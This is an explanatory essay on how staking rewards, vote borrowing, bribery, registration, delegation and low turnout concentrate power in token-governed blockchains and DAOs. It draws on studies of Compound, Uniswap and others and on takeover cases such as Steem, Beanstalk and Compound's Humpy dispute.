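If ten holders have one token each and one of them wins a reward of one token, each has a 10% chance of rising from a 10% share to 18.2% and a 90% chance of falling to 9.1%. Each holder's expected share is therefore still 10%. The argument that large holdings snowball leaves out how much share a large holder loses when someone else wins. With 100 tokens in total, that loss is about 0.1 percentage points for a holder of ten and about 0.01 for a holder of one.

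In Roşu and Saleh's model, buying more tokens gives an investor no expected advantage. She can expect more rewards, but new issuance also dilutes her larger holding, and at market prices the two effects cancel. This result assumes that investors care only about average returns and that large and small buyers pay the same price.

So proportional staking tends to preserve a network's initial distribution. A founder who begins with 30% can expect to have 30% decades later, which is a concern if 30% was already enough to win most votes. Roşu and Saleh warn against reading their result as general support for governing blockchains by stake.

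#### Early luck

Outcomes can vary widely around the average. Suppose two holders start with one token each and each reward is one token. Each holder has a 1 in 6 chance of winning the first five rewards, which would leave that holder with 86% of the tokens. If both had started with 1,000 tokens, the chance of the same streak would be about 1 in 32, and the winner would end up with roughly half.

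With a constant reward of one token, the variance of a holder's long-run share is

π(1 − π) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of tokens at launch. For someone who starts with half, the standard deviation is 29 percentage points if N is 2 and about 1 point if N is 2,000. Luck can therefore concentrate ownership even among people who start as equals. If ten people begin with one token each, the luckiest ends up with 29% on average.

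Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018) give a more extreme case in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*. Their hypothetical staking network copies Bitcoin's early schedule, starting with 50 tokens and adding 50 more with each block (a batch of transactions). A holder who begins with a third of the tokens will still have a third on average in the long run. But under the distribution they derive, she has a 39% chance of ending up with less than 10% and a 9% chance of ending up with more than 90%.

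Their remedy is a geometric schedule, in which each reward is a fixed percentage of the existing supply. Rewards start small, so early winners can't build a dominant share. Over 1,000 blocks, this cuts the variance from half of its theoretical maximum to about 5%. Roşu and Saleh confirm that the schedule is best over a fixed period, but they find that if the schedule continues forever, the spread keeps growing and, by their formula, one holder eventually owns everything.

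This can take a very long time. If each reward were a millionth of the supply and the network paid one every twelve seconds, the share of a holder who started with half of the tokens would typically drift by 5 percentage points over nearly 4,000 years. Early luck matters mainly in networks that launch with few tokens and large rewards.

#### People who don't stake

Holders who don't stake lose part of their share of the tokens even without bad luck. Suppose a network issues 10% more tokens each year and pays them all to stakers. After ten years, the supply is about 2.59 times its original size (1.1¹⁰). Someone who kept her tokens but never staked them has 1/2.59, or about 39%, of her original share. If half of the tokens were staked at the start and their owners restaked every reward, those owners' share would have grown from 50% to 81% of the supply.

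People who need tokens to pay for a service can't lock them up for long, while an investor who never uses the service can stake nearly all of hers. The investor resembles Trammell and Patel's patient savers, whose wealth outgrows everyone else's because they spend less of it.

Paying staking rewards in new tokens also gives stakers a reason to vote for more issuance. If everyone stakes, a higher reward doesn't change anyone's expected share. If many people don't, it shifts voting share from them to the stakers, who can then outvote them more easily in later votes. At 20% annual issuance, the non-staker would keep only 16% of her original share after ten years. The stakers may still hold back, since rapid issuance can scare off users and lower the value of everyone's tokens.

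#### Fixed costs and pools

Staking also costs money. If running the necessary computer costs $1,000 a year and staking pays 10%, someone with $10,000 of tokens spends her whole reward on the computer, so her share of the tokens shrinks as fast as a non-staker's. Someone with $10 million pays the same $1,000 and still earns 9.99%.

Small holders can share the cost by pooling their stakes under one operator. Pooling also reduces the effect of luck. By Fanti and colleagues' formula, a holder with 1% of the tokens who joins a pool with 20% cuts the variance of her future share by a factor of about 25. If everyone joined one pool, the variance would fall to zero.

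A pool operator might keep a tenth of the rewards as a fee. With 10% issuance, a member's tokens would then grow by 9% a year, and after ten years she would keep 91% of her original share, compared with 39% without staking. But if the operator also votes with the pooled tokens, she loses her vote, so pools can concentrate control even while ownership stays dispersed.

All of these calculations assume that everyone follows the protocol. A large staker may instead withhold the blocks she produces and release them later to displace other people's and collect more than her share of rewards. Fanti and colleagues find that compounding can make this cheating more effective, and that geometric rewards don't fix it.

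### Votes without ownership

An owner who votes to harm a network lowers the value of her own tokens. Suppose an attacker needs $10 million of tokens to pass a proposal that would pay him $1 million and cut the token price by 20%. If he owns the tokens, he loses $2 million on them, which is more than he gains. If he borrows them for a week at 3.3% a year, he pays about $6,000 in interest and returns the same number of tokens, so the lender bears the fall in price.

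Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has been the best-known critic of voting by token holdings, which he calls coin voting. He was complaining about its popularity by 2019, in *Governance, Part 2*. One of his examples was the blockchain EOS, which paid the operators elected by its token holders about $400 million a year in new tokens, making those posts worth competing for.

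Buterin later described the separation of votes from ownership as "unbundling". In a passage that FXStreet quoted in *Vitalik thinks token based decentralized governance is holding DeFi back* (2021), he explains that the borrower gets "governance power without economic interest", while the lender keeps the economic interest without the governance power. An attacker doesn't have to borrow the tokens he votes with. In *Votes as buy orders*, Buterin points out that someone could buy tokens and also short them, which means betting that their price will fall. He could then vote with the tokens, and if the vote ruined their value, his gain on the bet would offset his loss.

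In *How Much Does a Crypto-Vote Cost?* (January 2020), the venture capital firm Placeholder roughly estimated how much someone would save by borrowing voting tokens instead of buying them. Its example was 0x, a trading network where holders usually voted with about 6.5 million tokens, worth $1.3 million, on each decision. Borrowing that many for a day would have cost about $120 at the going rate.

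The $120 figure leaves out some obstacles. The borrower must put up assets as security, typically worth more than the loan. The lending market must also have enough tokens available, and a sudden rush to borrow them would raise the interest rate. Still, a rich attacker gets the security back afterwards. The attacker who drained the Beanstalk project in 2022 needed no security because they borrowed the money for the votes and repaid it within a single transaction. Requiring people to hold tokens for some time before voting stops the shortest loans but not hedging.

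#### Why small holders sell

Bribing voters can be just as cheap. Buterin explains in *Votes as buy orders* that a voter collects the whole of her bribe but bears only a small part of the harm. In a network worth $100 million, a proposal that destroyed a fifth of that value would cost someone with $10,000 of tokens $2,000. If her votes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, they protect only 20 cents of her money on average, so a $10 bribe looks like a good deal. An attacker could get 10% of the votes by bribing a thousand such people, for $10,000 in total. If the proposal passed, they would together lose $2 million.

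A bribe for votes can look like interest on a savings account. An exchange can pay customers interest on the governance tokens they deposit, then vote with those tokens to benefit itself. The customers may never learn that they have sold their votes.

A vote buyer also needs to know that the seller voted as agreed. Ordinary elections use secret ballots partly to stop buyers from checking votes. According to Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), blockchains usually record token votes in plain text, so a buyer can check them. Researchers have designed voting systems that resist bribery and coercion, but the standard designs rely on a trusted party to set up voters' secret keys. In a network that anyone can join, people make their own keys and can prove to a buyer how they used them.

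If these arguments are right, attacks should be common. Dale reports in *Tokens Don't Make a Democracy* that Buterin asked why there hadn't been more of them. Thin lending markets are a likely reason, since an attacker can't borrow many tokens when few are available to borrow. Founders and early investors may also hold enough votes to block an attack, so existing concentration can protect a network from a hostile outsider. Some small holders presumably turn down bribes because they care about the project, a motive not included in the arithmetic above.

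In *Moving beyond coin voting governance* (2021), Buterin argues that networks still need to make collective decisions because somebody has to maintain shared software and pay for work that benefits everyone. Ethereum was then issuing about $40 million a day in rewards for securing the network, roughly as much as the foundation behind it spent in a year. A DAO can direct some of that money to developers without a fixed list of recipients. Buterin objects to using tokens as the only legitimate source of votes. The Block reported in *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) that he still considers the usual DAO design inefficient and vulnerable to capture.

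### When does a large holder do harm?

More concentration could make a network either safer or more dangerous, because a large holder has more votes but also more to lose if she keeps her tokens. Han, Lee and Li model this trade-off in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*. One large holder faces many small users, who all oppose a proposal that would benefit her privately and reduce the value of the tokens. If she has less than half of the votes, she can buy the votes she lacks on the market, but her buying pushes up the price. She goes ahead if her private benefit exceeds the loss on her own tokens plus the trading costs.

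In a simplified version with invented numbers, the network is worth $100 million, the proposal would destroy 20% of that, and going from a share y of the votes to half costs 100(0.5 − y)² million dollars in trading losses.

| Starting share | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on her own tokens | $2m | $8m | $14m |
| Cost of reaching half | $16m | $1m | $0 |
| Private benefit needed | $18m | $9m | $14m |

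The holder with 40% is the most dangerous because she can cheaply buy the remaining votes she needs for a majority, and other people would bear most of the damage. The holder with 70% already has control, but she would bear most of the damage herself.

Low turnout makes small stakes much more dangerous than they appear in the table. If only 10% of the other tokens vote, the holder with 10% already has enough votes to win without buying any, so the private benefit she needs falls from $18 million to $2 million.

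#### The test on 570 DAOs

Han and colleagues tested the model on votes from 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. They measured concentration by squaring each voter's share of the votes cast and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if one person casts every vote. They then compared concentration with the next week's growth in the value of the assets deposited in each network.

Their headline estimate is that a one-standard-deviation rise in concentration goes with 3.9 percentage points less growth per week. That is very large compared with average weekly growth of −0.9%, and it omits part of their equation, in which the negative effect weakens as concentration rises and turns positive above 0.67. For a one-standard-deviation rise from the average concentration of 0.32, the full equation implies a drop in weekly growth of about 1 to 2 points. In an earlier draft, *DAO Governance*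 (2023), they estimated a drop of 1.1 points using data from 207 DAOs.

The direction of causation is harder to establish, because networks in trouble may lose their small voters first, which would concentrate the remaining votes. Han and colleagues tried to address this by studying airdrops, in which a project gives tokens to current or potential users. Concentration fell after airdrops, and estimates using the change predicted from airdrops were broadly similar. But a project chooses when to hold an airdrop, and free tokens also advertise it, so growth could rise for reasons unrelated to voting. The results also held when the researchers measured growth in users instead of deposits.

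#### What softens the harm

In the model, a large holder has more to lose when the network is more valuable, and the data are consistent with this. Han and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in concentration slows a network's weekly growth, and that each doubling of the network's deposits reduces this effect by about 0.9 points. Safety and size can also reinforce each other, because more users make the network more valuable, which discourages the large holder from damaging it, which attracts more users. The same process can also work in reverse and leave a network small and badly run.

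Tokens that are hard to trade also help limit a large holder's control, because the holder has to pay more to buy the votes they lack. Han and colleagues compare this to quadratic voting, in which each additional vote costs more than the last. A one-standard-deviation rise in illiquidity was associated with 2.4 points more weekly growth where the top three voters cast less than half of the votes. The benefit disappeared where they cast at least half, as one would expect if they no longer needed to buy more votes.

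The last condition is long-term commitment. Some DAOs give more votes to people who lock up their tokens for longer, up to four years at the exchange Curve. In the model, this discourages a large holder from pushing through a damaging proposal and then selling their tokens. DAOs whose members voted with staked or locked tokens grew 5.6 to 7.2 points faster per week than the others, and 8.4 to 9.0 points faster than similar DAOs of about the same size.

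Those figures are too large to attribute to locking alone. Growing an extra 5.6% a week would make a network about seventeen times as large after a year as an otherwise identical one. Locked tokens can also count as deposits, which would raise measured growth automatically. That wouldn't affect the number of users, which grew 3.5 to 5.7 points faster, but projects may also adopt locking when they are already doing well.

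Illiquid tokens and long lock-ups can entrench incumbents because they make a takeover more expensive both for a newcomer with bad intentions and for one who wants to remove a bad incumbent. Locking also gives the most votes per token to people who can do without their money for four years, who are seldom the people who need the tokens to use the network.

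## Voting records of organisations run by token holders

Because a DAO's ledger is public, researchers can trace how a person's tokens become votes and how those votes change the rules. They cannot trace as exactly how a rich shareholder influences a company's rules or a rich donor influences a country's. DAOs also set out to spread power. However, one vote per token ties power to wealth more directly than most institutions do, so evidence from DAOs may overstate how much control wealth gives people elsewhere.

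### From wallet records to measures of control

Each time somebody moves a token, appoints a delegate or votes, the token's software logs the event. Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, extracted these logs for the lending service Compound from their own full copy of the Ethereum ledger. They collected about 1.9 million transfers, 12,000 changes of delegate and 9,500 votes up to November 2022. Researchers can use such logs to work out how many votes each wallet had when a ballot opened.

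Learning who owns the wallets is much harder. Messias and colleagues used public labels and proofs of ownership that some people publish voluntarily, then merged wallets with the same owner. They could identify only 114 of Compound's 3,335 voters, but these included the owners of half the wallets that had ranked among the ten most powerful on at least one proposal.

When people hold tokens in several wallets, voting power in a DAO looks less concentrated than it is. Many DAOs don't let a wallet split its tokens between delegates, so anyone who wants two delegates needs two wallets. Exchanges make voting power look more concentrated than it is, because one exchange wallet may hold tokens for thousands of customers.

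Researchers then summarise the distribution, often with the Nakamoto coefficient, which is the smallest number of voters who together have more than half of the votes. It can give a different result from the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. Five holders with 20 tokens each have a Gini coefficient of 0 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 3. If 95 newcomers join with a hundredth of a token each, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.94, but the Nakamoto coefficient stays at 3 because it still takes three of the original holders to outvote everyone else.

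Measured concentration also depends on whether researchers count all delegated votes or only the votes cast. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, counted all delegated votes. In March 2022, 8 delegates held a majority at Compound, 11 at the exchange Uniswap and 18 at ENS, which gives Ethereum addresses readable names. Messias and colleagues counted the votes cast on 126 Compound proposals. On average, 2.84 voters supplied half the votes on a proposal, and the number never exceeded five. For half of the proposals that took effect, two voters had enough votes to meet the quorum and pass the proposal by themselves.

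The two results are compatible because most delegates don't vote. Fritsch and colleagues found that less than 15% of circulating tokens took part in an average vote at Compound and Uniswap, so 7.5% of circulating tokens would have been enough to win. By comparison, turnout at American shareholder meetings is about 70%.

### How the electorate shrinks

In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues looked for causes of centralization in the rules of these organisations (DAOs). They chose 48 public DAOs on Ethereum with the largest treasuries, read their contract code, and recorded who held the tokens on 1 September 2025. They concluded that registration, staking and delegation all tend to leave control with fewer people, although DAOs adopted them for good reasons.

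#### Registration

A young DAO often holds many of its own tokens in its treasury or has promised them to staff who haven't yet earned them. In a company, the equivalent shares carry no votes. A DAO's tokens are all identical, so its software can't identify the reserved ones from the tokens alone. Many DAOs therefore require wallets to register before their tokens can vote. The contracts that hold reserved tokens can be written without the registration function, which keeps those tokens from voting.

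Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require holders to register tokens to vote. In 32 of those, holders had registered fewer than half of the eligible tokens, and the average was 21%. Two of the four exceptions register tokens automatically. Identity checks can deter even more holders. At the lender Goldfinch, which requires them, only 0.43% of tokens were registered. Registration also sometimes fails as a safeguard, as one DAO had allowed treasury tokens to be registered and five had allowed staff to register tokens they had not yet earned.

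Pahari and colleagues traced many of the unregistered tokens to exchanges and lending programs, where people leave them to trade or earn interest. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these platforms held more tokens than all registered voters combined. Their customers usually can't vote, and other holders don't want the exchanges to vote on customers' behalf. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, it withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. The staking service Lido doesn't require voters to register, and Binance holds more of its tokens than anyone else. Pahari and colleagues think Binance could guarantee the outcome of Lido's votes if it took part.

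#### Staking

Some DAOs require holders to stake their tokens, giving up the freedom to sell them, in order to vote. The rule is meant to stop people from buying tokens just for one vote, and none of the DAOs that have it had suffered such an attack. But many holders would rather stay free to sell than vote. Across the 15 DAOs that require staking, the median share of tokens staked was 27.4%.

Some DAOs share profits with holders who lock up their tokens, and give the largest share to those who lock them up longest, sometimes for four years. A holder can avoid the wait by permanently handing her tokens to an intermediary, which locks them up and gives her a substitute she can sell at any time. She receives her share of the profits, less a fee, and the intermediary gets the votes. Convex controls 53% of the votes at the exchange Curve this way, Aura controls 65% at Balancer, and StakeDAO controls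 57% at Angle, which issues a digital currency.

Angle is the most striking case, because its holders had staked only 1.6% of all issued tokens. StakeDAO has a majority with less than 1% of issued tokens if it locks its tokens for the maximum time. Low turnout likewise reduces the share needed for a majority in the threshold formula, but here the rules make abstaining profitable.

An intermediary may itself be a DAO. Messias and colleagues describe Convex as a DAO whose token holders vote outside the blockchain, after which any three of five key holders carry out the result. The key holders can refuse if they think a decision is harmful. Curve's records alone would show one very large voter, but not Convex's internal vote or the key holders' role.

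#### Delegation

Delegation raises participation by giving busy holders' votes to someone who will use them, but it can also concentrate many small holders' votes in a few well-known delegates. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. The gap was 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. The difference was negligible in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, so this mechanism explains less than the other two. The trading network 0x lets a wallet split its votes among several delegates, and delegation there spread power out. Pahari and colleagues recommend that other DAOs allow split delegation, and they want exchanges to pass votes back to their customers.

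With all three mechanisms at work, the ten largest voters had more than half of the votes in 39 of the 48 DAOs.

#### The power to create tokens

Thirty of the 48 DAOs have no cap on the total number of tokens they may create. Eleven of the thirty limit annual growth, typically to 1–2%, but the other 19 have no limit at all. In principle, a majority that controls the votes there could entrench itself by issuing new tokens to its allies' wallets and diluting everyone else. Pahari and colleagues raise unlimited issuance only as a concern and give no example of large holders using it in this way.

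### Who holds the tokens, and who votes

In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank team, Born, Gati and colleagues, tried to identify the largest token holders and most active voters in four DAOs: the lenders Aave and MakerDAO, the exchange Uniswap, and Ampleforth, whose currency adjusts its own supply. The paper came out in 2026, but its data are from late 2022 and May 2023.

| | Aave | Ampleforth | MakerDAO | Uniswap |
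|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held by top five, October 2022 | 49% | 57% | 36% | 47% |
| Held by top five, May 2023 | 48% | 59% | 38% | 46% |
| Held by top 100, May 2023 | 83% | 93% | 84% | 85% |
| Held at centralised exchanges, October 2022 | 16% | 19% | 8% | 3% |
| Share of circulating tokens delegated | Unknown | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| Top voters' share of delegated tokens | Unknown | 96% (20 voters) | 66% (10 voters) | 52% (18 voters) |

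The top rows may overstate how concentrated voting power is. Addresses linked to Uniswap itself held 43% of its tokens, nearly as much as the top five holders together. Born and colleagues couldn't tell whether those tokens sit in the treasury, where they normally can't be used to vote, or belong to founders and developers, in which case a few insiders may have a decisive block of votes.

The last row is more worrying, because Ampleforth's top 20 voters had 96% of the delegated tokens. But that was only 4.8% of the tokens in circulation, so other holders could easily outvote them if they delegated their own tokens.

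Most of the top voters were delegates. Born and colleagues searched for their pseudonyms on forums, social media and a code-sharing site, but couldn't identify 25 of the 68 top voters in the first period or 23 of the 50 in the second. They classed 14 of the 68 as private individuals, 13 as blockchain companies, 8 as student blockchain societies and 5 as venture capital firms or hedge funds.

These categories may hide connections between voters. Uniswap's top voter in both periods was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). According to *Blockchain Governance* (2024), a16z had delegated more than half of its votes at Uniswap and Compound to others and was still one of the most powerful voters at both. About half of these delegations went to university blockchain clubs, so a club recorded as an independent voter may owe its influence to a16z.

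Holders can dismiss a delegate at any time, which should make delegates answer to the people whose votes they cast. This protects small holders less when one large holder supplies most of a delegate's votes. Fritsch and colleagues called someone a community delegate if no single holder supplied half of their votes. Community delegates had about 60% of the votes at ENS but less than 10% at Compound and Uniswap. Most of the power at those two organisations lay with delegates who depended on one large holder, and in many cases the delegate and the holder may have been the same person.

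### Do large holders get their way?

Large holders seldom have to overrule smaller ones. Fritsch and colleagues compared the votes of the largest delegates, who together held at least 90% of the voting power, with those of all other delegates. The two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 proposals at Compound and 1 of 10 at Uniswap. One Compound delegate could have reversed the result of five of the nine votes they took part in, but the large delegates rarely changed a result.

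This is good evidence against the idea that a few rich voters constantly impose their will on a hostile majority, but weaker evidence that small holders have any influence. Compound's proposals received 89% support on average, with a median of 99.99%, which suggests that people settle most disagreements before the vote or drop proposals that would lose. Large holders also have more say over what comes to a vote, because most people need 25,000 delegated tokens to make a proposal at Compound (65,000 before a 2022 rule change). Ideas that the main voters dislike may therefore never appear in the records.

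Many small holders who vote can hardly expect to affect the result. Half of the votes at Compound carried a tenth of a token or less, and 18% carried no tokens. Voting cost $7.88 in network fees on average, though the median was $1.48. People who pay to cast a vote that carries no tokens are presumably showing support, so their agreement with the large delegates may be weak evidence of what other small holders want.

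Born and colleagues sorted 248 DAO proposals by subject, including every proposal from three of the DAOs and the latest 100 from MakerDAO. The largest group, 28%, changed risk settings such as how much customers may borrow, and another 23% added assets that people could trade or borrow against. Only two proposals fell under "governance parameters", which cover matters such as board members and who holds the keys. The paper appears to class changes to quorums as risk settings, so the number of votes on rules about power may be somewhat higher. Even so, there is little sign that large holders are rewriting those rules, though they may not need to if the existing ones suit them.

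Changes to routine settings can be worth a lot to some voters. Messias and colleagues describe how Alameda Research, a trading firm linked to the failed exchange FTX, sponsored Compound proposals to let customers borrow against a token that tracks the price of Bitcoin, one of which passed. Alameda was among the largest issuers of that token and traded heavily with borrowed money, so it may have gained from the change, although other customers could use it too.

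Token holders can also spend a network's treasury on political influence outside the network. In a small example from July 2021, Uniswap's voters gave $20 million to a new lobbying group, the DeFi Education Fund, a decision that Fritsch and colleagues call somewhat controversial.

A small active electorate has the advantage of speed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, MakerDAO held about $3.1 billion of a digital dollar whose issuer kept some of its reserves at the bank. MakerDAO's voters approved and enacted emergency limits within 48 hours.

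### Does concentration fall with age?

Tokens may spread out as founders sell and new users arrive, and at Uniswap this seems to have happened slowly. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) covers Uniswap votes from September 2020 to April 2022 and finds that concentration declined gradually from a very high level. Over the whole period, the largest voter cast 46% of the votes on an average proposal, and the largest two cast 65%.

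*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that it took 13 delegates to reach a majority of delegated votes at Compound and 16 at Uniswap, compared with the 8 and 11 that Fritsch and colleagues found in 2022. At ENS the number fell from 18 to one. The studies may have used different counting methods, and the ENS result may not reflect a takeover. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had registered treasury tokens to vote, and they cite its announcement of a special veto account. If that account is the single delegate, the concentration may be a deliberate safeguard.

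Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence in *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, a study of 100 DAOs formed between 2019 and 2023. They chose the DAOs from a list of 2,391 to cover different purposes, treasury sizes, voting systems and token types. Voting became more concentrated over time in most of the finance, investment and infrastructure DAOs, including Lido and the exchange SushiSwap, but less concentrated in some social and research DAOs, such as CityDAO and LexDAO. Exceptions included Curve, where voting became slightly less concentrated, and Gitcoin, where it became more concentrated.

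Sharma and colleagues also found that votes were more unequal where people could trade the tokens, which fits the idea that concentration comes from being able to buy votes. But most DAOs whose tokens had no market value were social or research groups, which may attract fewer large investors for other reasons. The difference was also clear only in the Gini coefficient, which can rise simply because many people with tiny holdings have joined. In Fritsch and colleagues' data, the Gini coefficient seemed to be rising even though the number of delegates needed for a majority was also rising, which suggests that power was becoming less concentrated.

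Control therefore doesn't reliably become more dispersed just because an organisation gets older, at least over the few years that these records cover. The records also don't establish that the same people stay in charge. Uniswap's top voter was the same in both of the ECB team's snapshots, but the snapshots were only about five months apart.

### Moving decisions away from token holders

By 2026, more projects were asking whether it still made sense for a company to build the software while a DAO votes on it. In *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*, the crypto news outlet The Defiant reported governance disputes at some of the DAOs in the ECB study.

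A few organisations limit what token holders decide. At the art marketplace Rarible, a three-member security council can veto proposals it considers malicious. RnDAO and LaborDAO rely on discussion and informal polls. At the game network Illuvium and at ParagonsDAO, holders elect a council of seven for six months, and each member has one vote no matter how many tokens elected them. This stops large holders from deciding every question directly, although they can still help choose the council. The elections take place outside the blockchain, so outgoing members must themselves hand over the keys.

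Pahari and colleagues left out DAOs that hadn't held a vote in the previous six months and those, such as Graph Protocol, where a small group makes every decision. The 48 DAOs they studied are therefore ones where token holders still vote. Their records can't show how often a few holders in other DAOs made everyone else's vote pointless and voting stopped as a result.

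## Takeovers and failed takeovers of token-run organisations

Large token holders seldom have to overrule everyone else. The exception is a takeover, in which someone gathers enough votes to pass a proposal that most other voters would reject.

### Steem

Steem is a blockchain for a blogging site called Steemit. Holders who lock up their tokens elect the network's operators, called witnesses, who add blocks to the ledger and choose which version of the software to run. A holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they have locked, and they can delegate that vote, according to *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020).

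In early 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of another blockchain, Tron, bought the company behind Steemit and its large holding of tokens. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of attacks on DAOs, puts his share at 30% of the supply, while Modern Consensus' *Huobi, Binance Steemed at Justin Sun Hive Takeover* puts it at 65 million tokens, with 20% of the votes. On 24 February the witnesses changed the software so that he couldn't vote with these tokens.

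Sun got the votes he needed from three exchanges. On 2 March, Huobi, Binance and Poloniex locked up more than 42 million tokens that, according to DSHR's Blog (2020), they were holding for their customers. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that Sun's side then replaced all of the top 20 witnesses and got its own votes back.

By the next day, Huobi and Binance had withdrawn their votes and denied taking bribes, and several Steemit employees, including its lead blockchain developer, had resigned, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Two weeks later, leading Steem developers announced Hive, a copy of the blockchain that would give Steem holders matching tokens but leave out Sun's 65 million. Both exchanges supported it. Sun kept control of Steem, but many of its developers and users left for Hive.

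Sun also had some grounds for complaint. He had paid for his tokens, and a small group of operators first disabled them and then helped start a copy of the blockchain without them. That group may not have represented small holders well. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019), published ten months before the dispute, found that the witness seats seldom changed hands and suggested that a few large holders might already control them.

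### Beanstalk and Build Finance

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to keep a stable value. A two-thirds majority could immediately carry out an emergency proposal that was at least 24 hours old. On 17 April 2022, after waiting out the 24 hours, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion to get the votes, emptied the treasury and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Accounts of the attacker's share of the votes range from 67% (Han, Lee and Li, *A Review of DAO Governance*, 2025) to 80% (*Balancing Security and Liquidity*, 2025).

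Beanstalk's 24-hour wait failed because it applied to the proposal and not to the votes. Members who read the proposal saw what looked like a donation to Ukraine, and they couldn't see a hostile majority because none existed yet. Beanstalk later required a group of human key holders to approve changes.

Build Finance, a DAO that backed new crypto projects, also lost control of its rules, though it lost much less money. On 9 February 2022, a holder proposed to give themselves the power to create the DAO's tokens. Members raised the alarm in the group's chat and voted the proposal down. The next day, the holder moved their tokens to another wallet and tried again. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"*, they had also disabled chat features that would have alerted more members. The second proposal passed, and the holder created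 new tokens and sold them. The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022) reported that the holder also had full control of the treasury.

The members couldn't vote to reverse this, because the attacker now controlled the program that counted votes and carried out the results. The case also shows the danger of letting someone issue unlimited tokens, although this attacker used the new tokens to make money, not to outvote anyone. An attacker doesn't always need a large holding. At Yuan Finance in 2021, someone bought 4% of the tokens, passed a similar proposal and took about $280,000.

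### Compound

In 2024, a pseudonymous large holder called Humpy and an associated group, the Golden Boys, asked Compound three times to put some of its COMP tokens under the group's control. They said the aim was to earn a return for COMP holders. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traced the votes on the blockchain.

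| Proposal made | Tokens requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 15 July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 24 July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The third request was worth about $24 million and passed with 51.8% of the vote. Only 57 addresses took part, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Pahari and colleagues linked 29 addresses to the winning side. Over four months, those addresses had accumulated about 682,000 tokens, mostly through exchanges, though Humpy had borrowed 118,089 of them from Compound. People on Compound's forum had suspected a holding of about 325,000. In the vote, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, which left them little time to discover the larger holding.

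Pahari and colleagues think that opponents stopped bothering to vote after two easy wins. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 55,000 more votes went against the third proposal than the second. But the opposition in May would have been enough to defeat the July proposal. In August, voters cast 1,398,783 votes for a proposal to let a guardian cancel malicious proposals, and none against. So Compound's other voters had more than enough tokens to beat the group, but many didn't know in time that their votes were needed.

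Nobody at Compound could cancel the third proposal, so Compound negotiated. Humpy agreed to drop it. In return, Compound's head of business development proposed paying 30% of current and future reserves to people who staked COMP, as Haig reported in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*. This would benefit Humpy as well as everyone else who staked.

Many Compound members called this an attack. It also resembles the way activist investors buy a stake in a company, threaten its management and settle for a payout. Han, Lee and Li describe several such campaigns in DAOs. The group also had money at risk. At the price implied by the $24 million figure, the tokens it got through exchanges were worth about $27 million. The 6.7% fall in COMP reported in CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) would have cost it about $1.8 million.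 That may be one reason the group settled for a share of the reserves. Beanstalk's attacker held the votes for only a moment, so had no such reason to care what happened to the token.

### A large holder that lost

In February 2023, the developer 0xPlasma Labs proposed launching a new version of Uniswap on another blockchain, BNB Chain. It wanted to connect the two through Wormhole, a bridge that carries assets and messages between blockchains. The venture capital firm a16z had invested in a competing bridge, LayerZero, and cast 15 million votes against the proposal. The firm said it was worried about security, since Wormhole had lost $326 million in a hack the year before. At one point a16z accounted for about half of the votes cast, according to CryptoPotato, but CoinDesk (2023) reported that the proposal passed.

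The result depended partly on votes that a16z had delegated. According to Blockworks' *A16z Delegated to Group that Opposed Its Vote on Uniswap*, the firm owned about 64 million tokens, and a University of Michigan blockchain group that held some of its votes supported the proposal. This is good evidence that at least one of the student clubs with a16z's votes makes its own decisions, but weaker evidence that small holders can defeat a very large one. A proposal needed 40 million votes for a quorum, so a16z might well have won if it had kept all its votes.

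In an earlier poll, a16z came even closer to getting the result it wanted. Uniswap's voters chose Wormhole over LayerZero by 28 million votes to 17 million, but a16z couldn't take part for technical reasons. An a16z partner said the firm would have given LayerZero 15 million votes, according to The Block's *A16z votes against proposal to deploy latest Uniswap iteration on BNB Chain*. LayerZero would then have won by 32 million to 28 million.

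### What decided the outcomes

Low turnout made most of these takeovers affordable. Across 26 DAOs, Feichtinger and colleagues found that, on average, holders used only 5% of all tokens in recent votes. The Build Finance case suggests that attention matters as much as the number of tokens, because the same holder lost when members were alert and won a day later when they weren't. In 2023, someone submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to Synthetify, a dormant DAO, to test whether voters were paying attention, then passed a proposal that took its funds.

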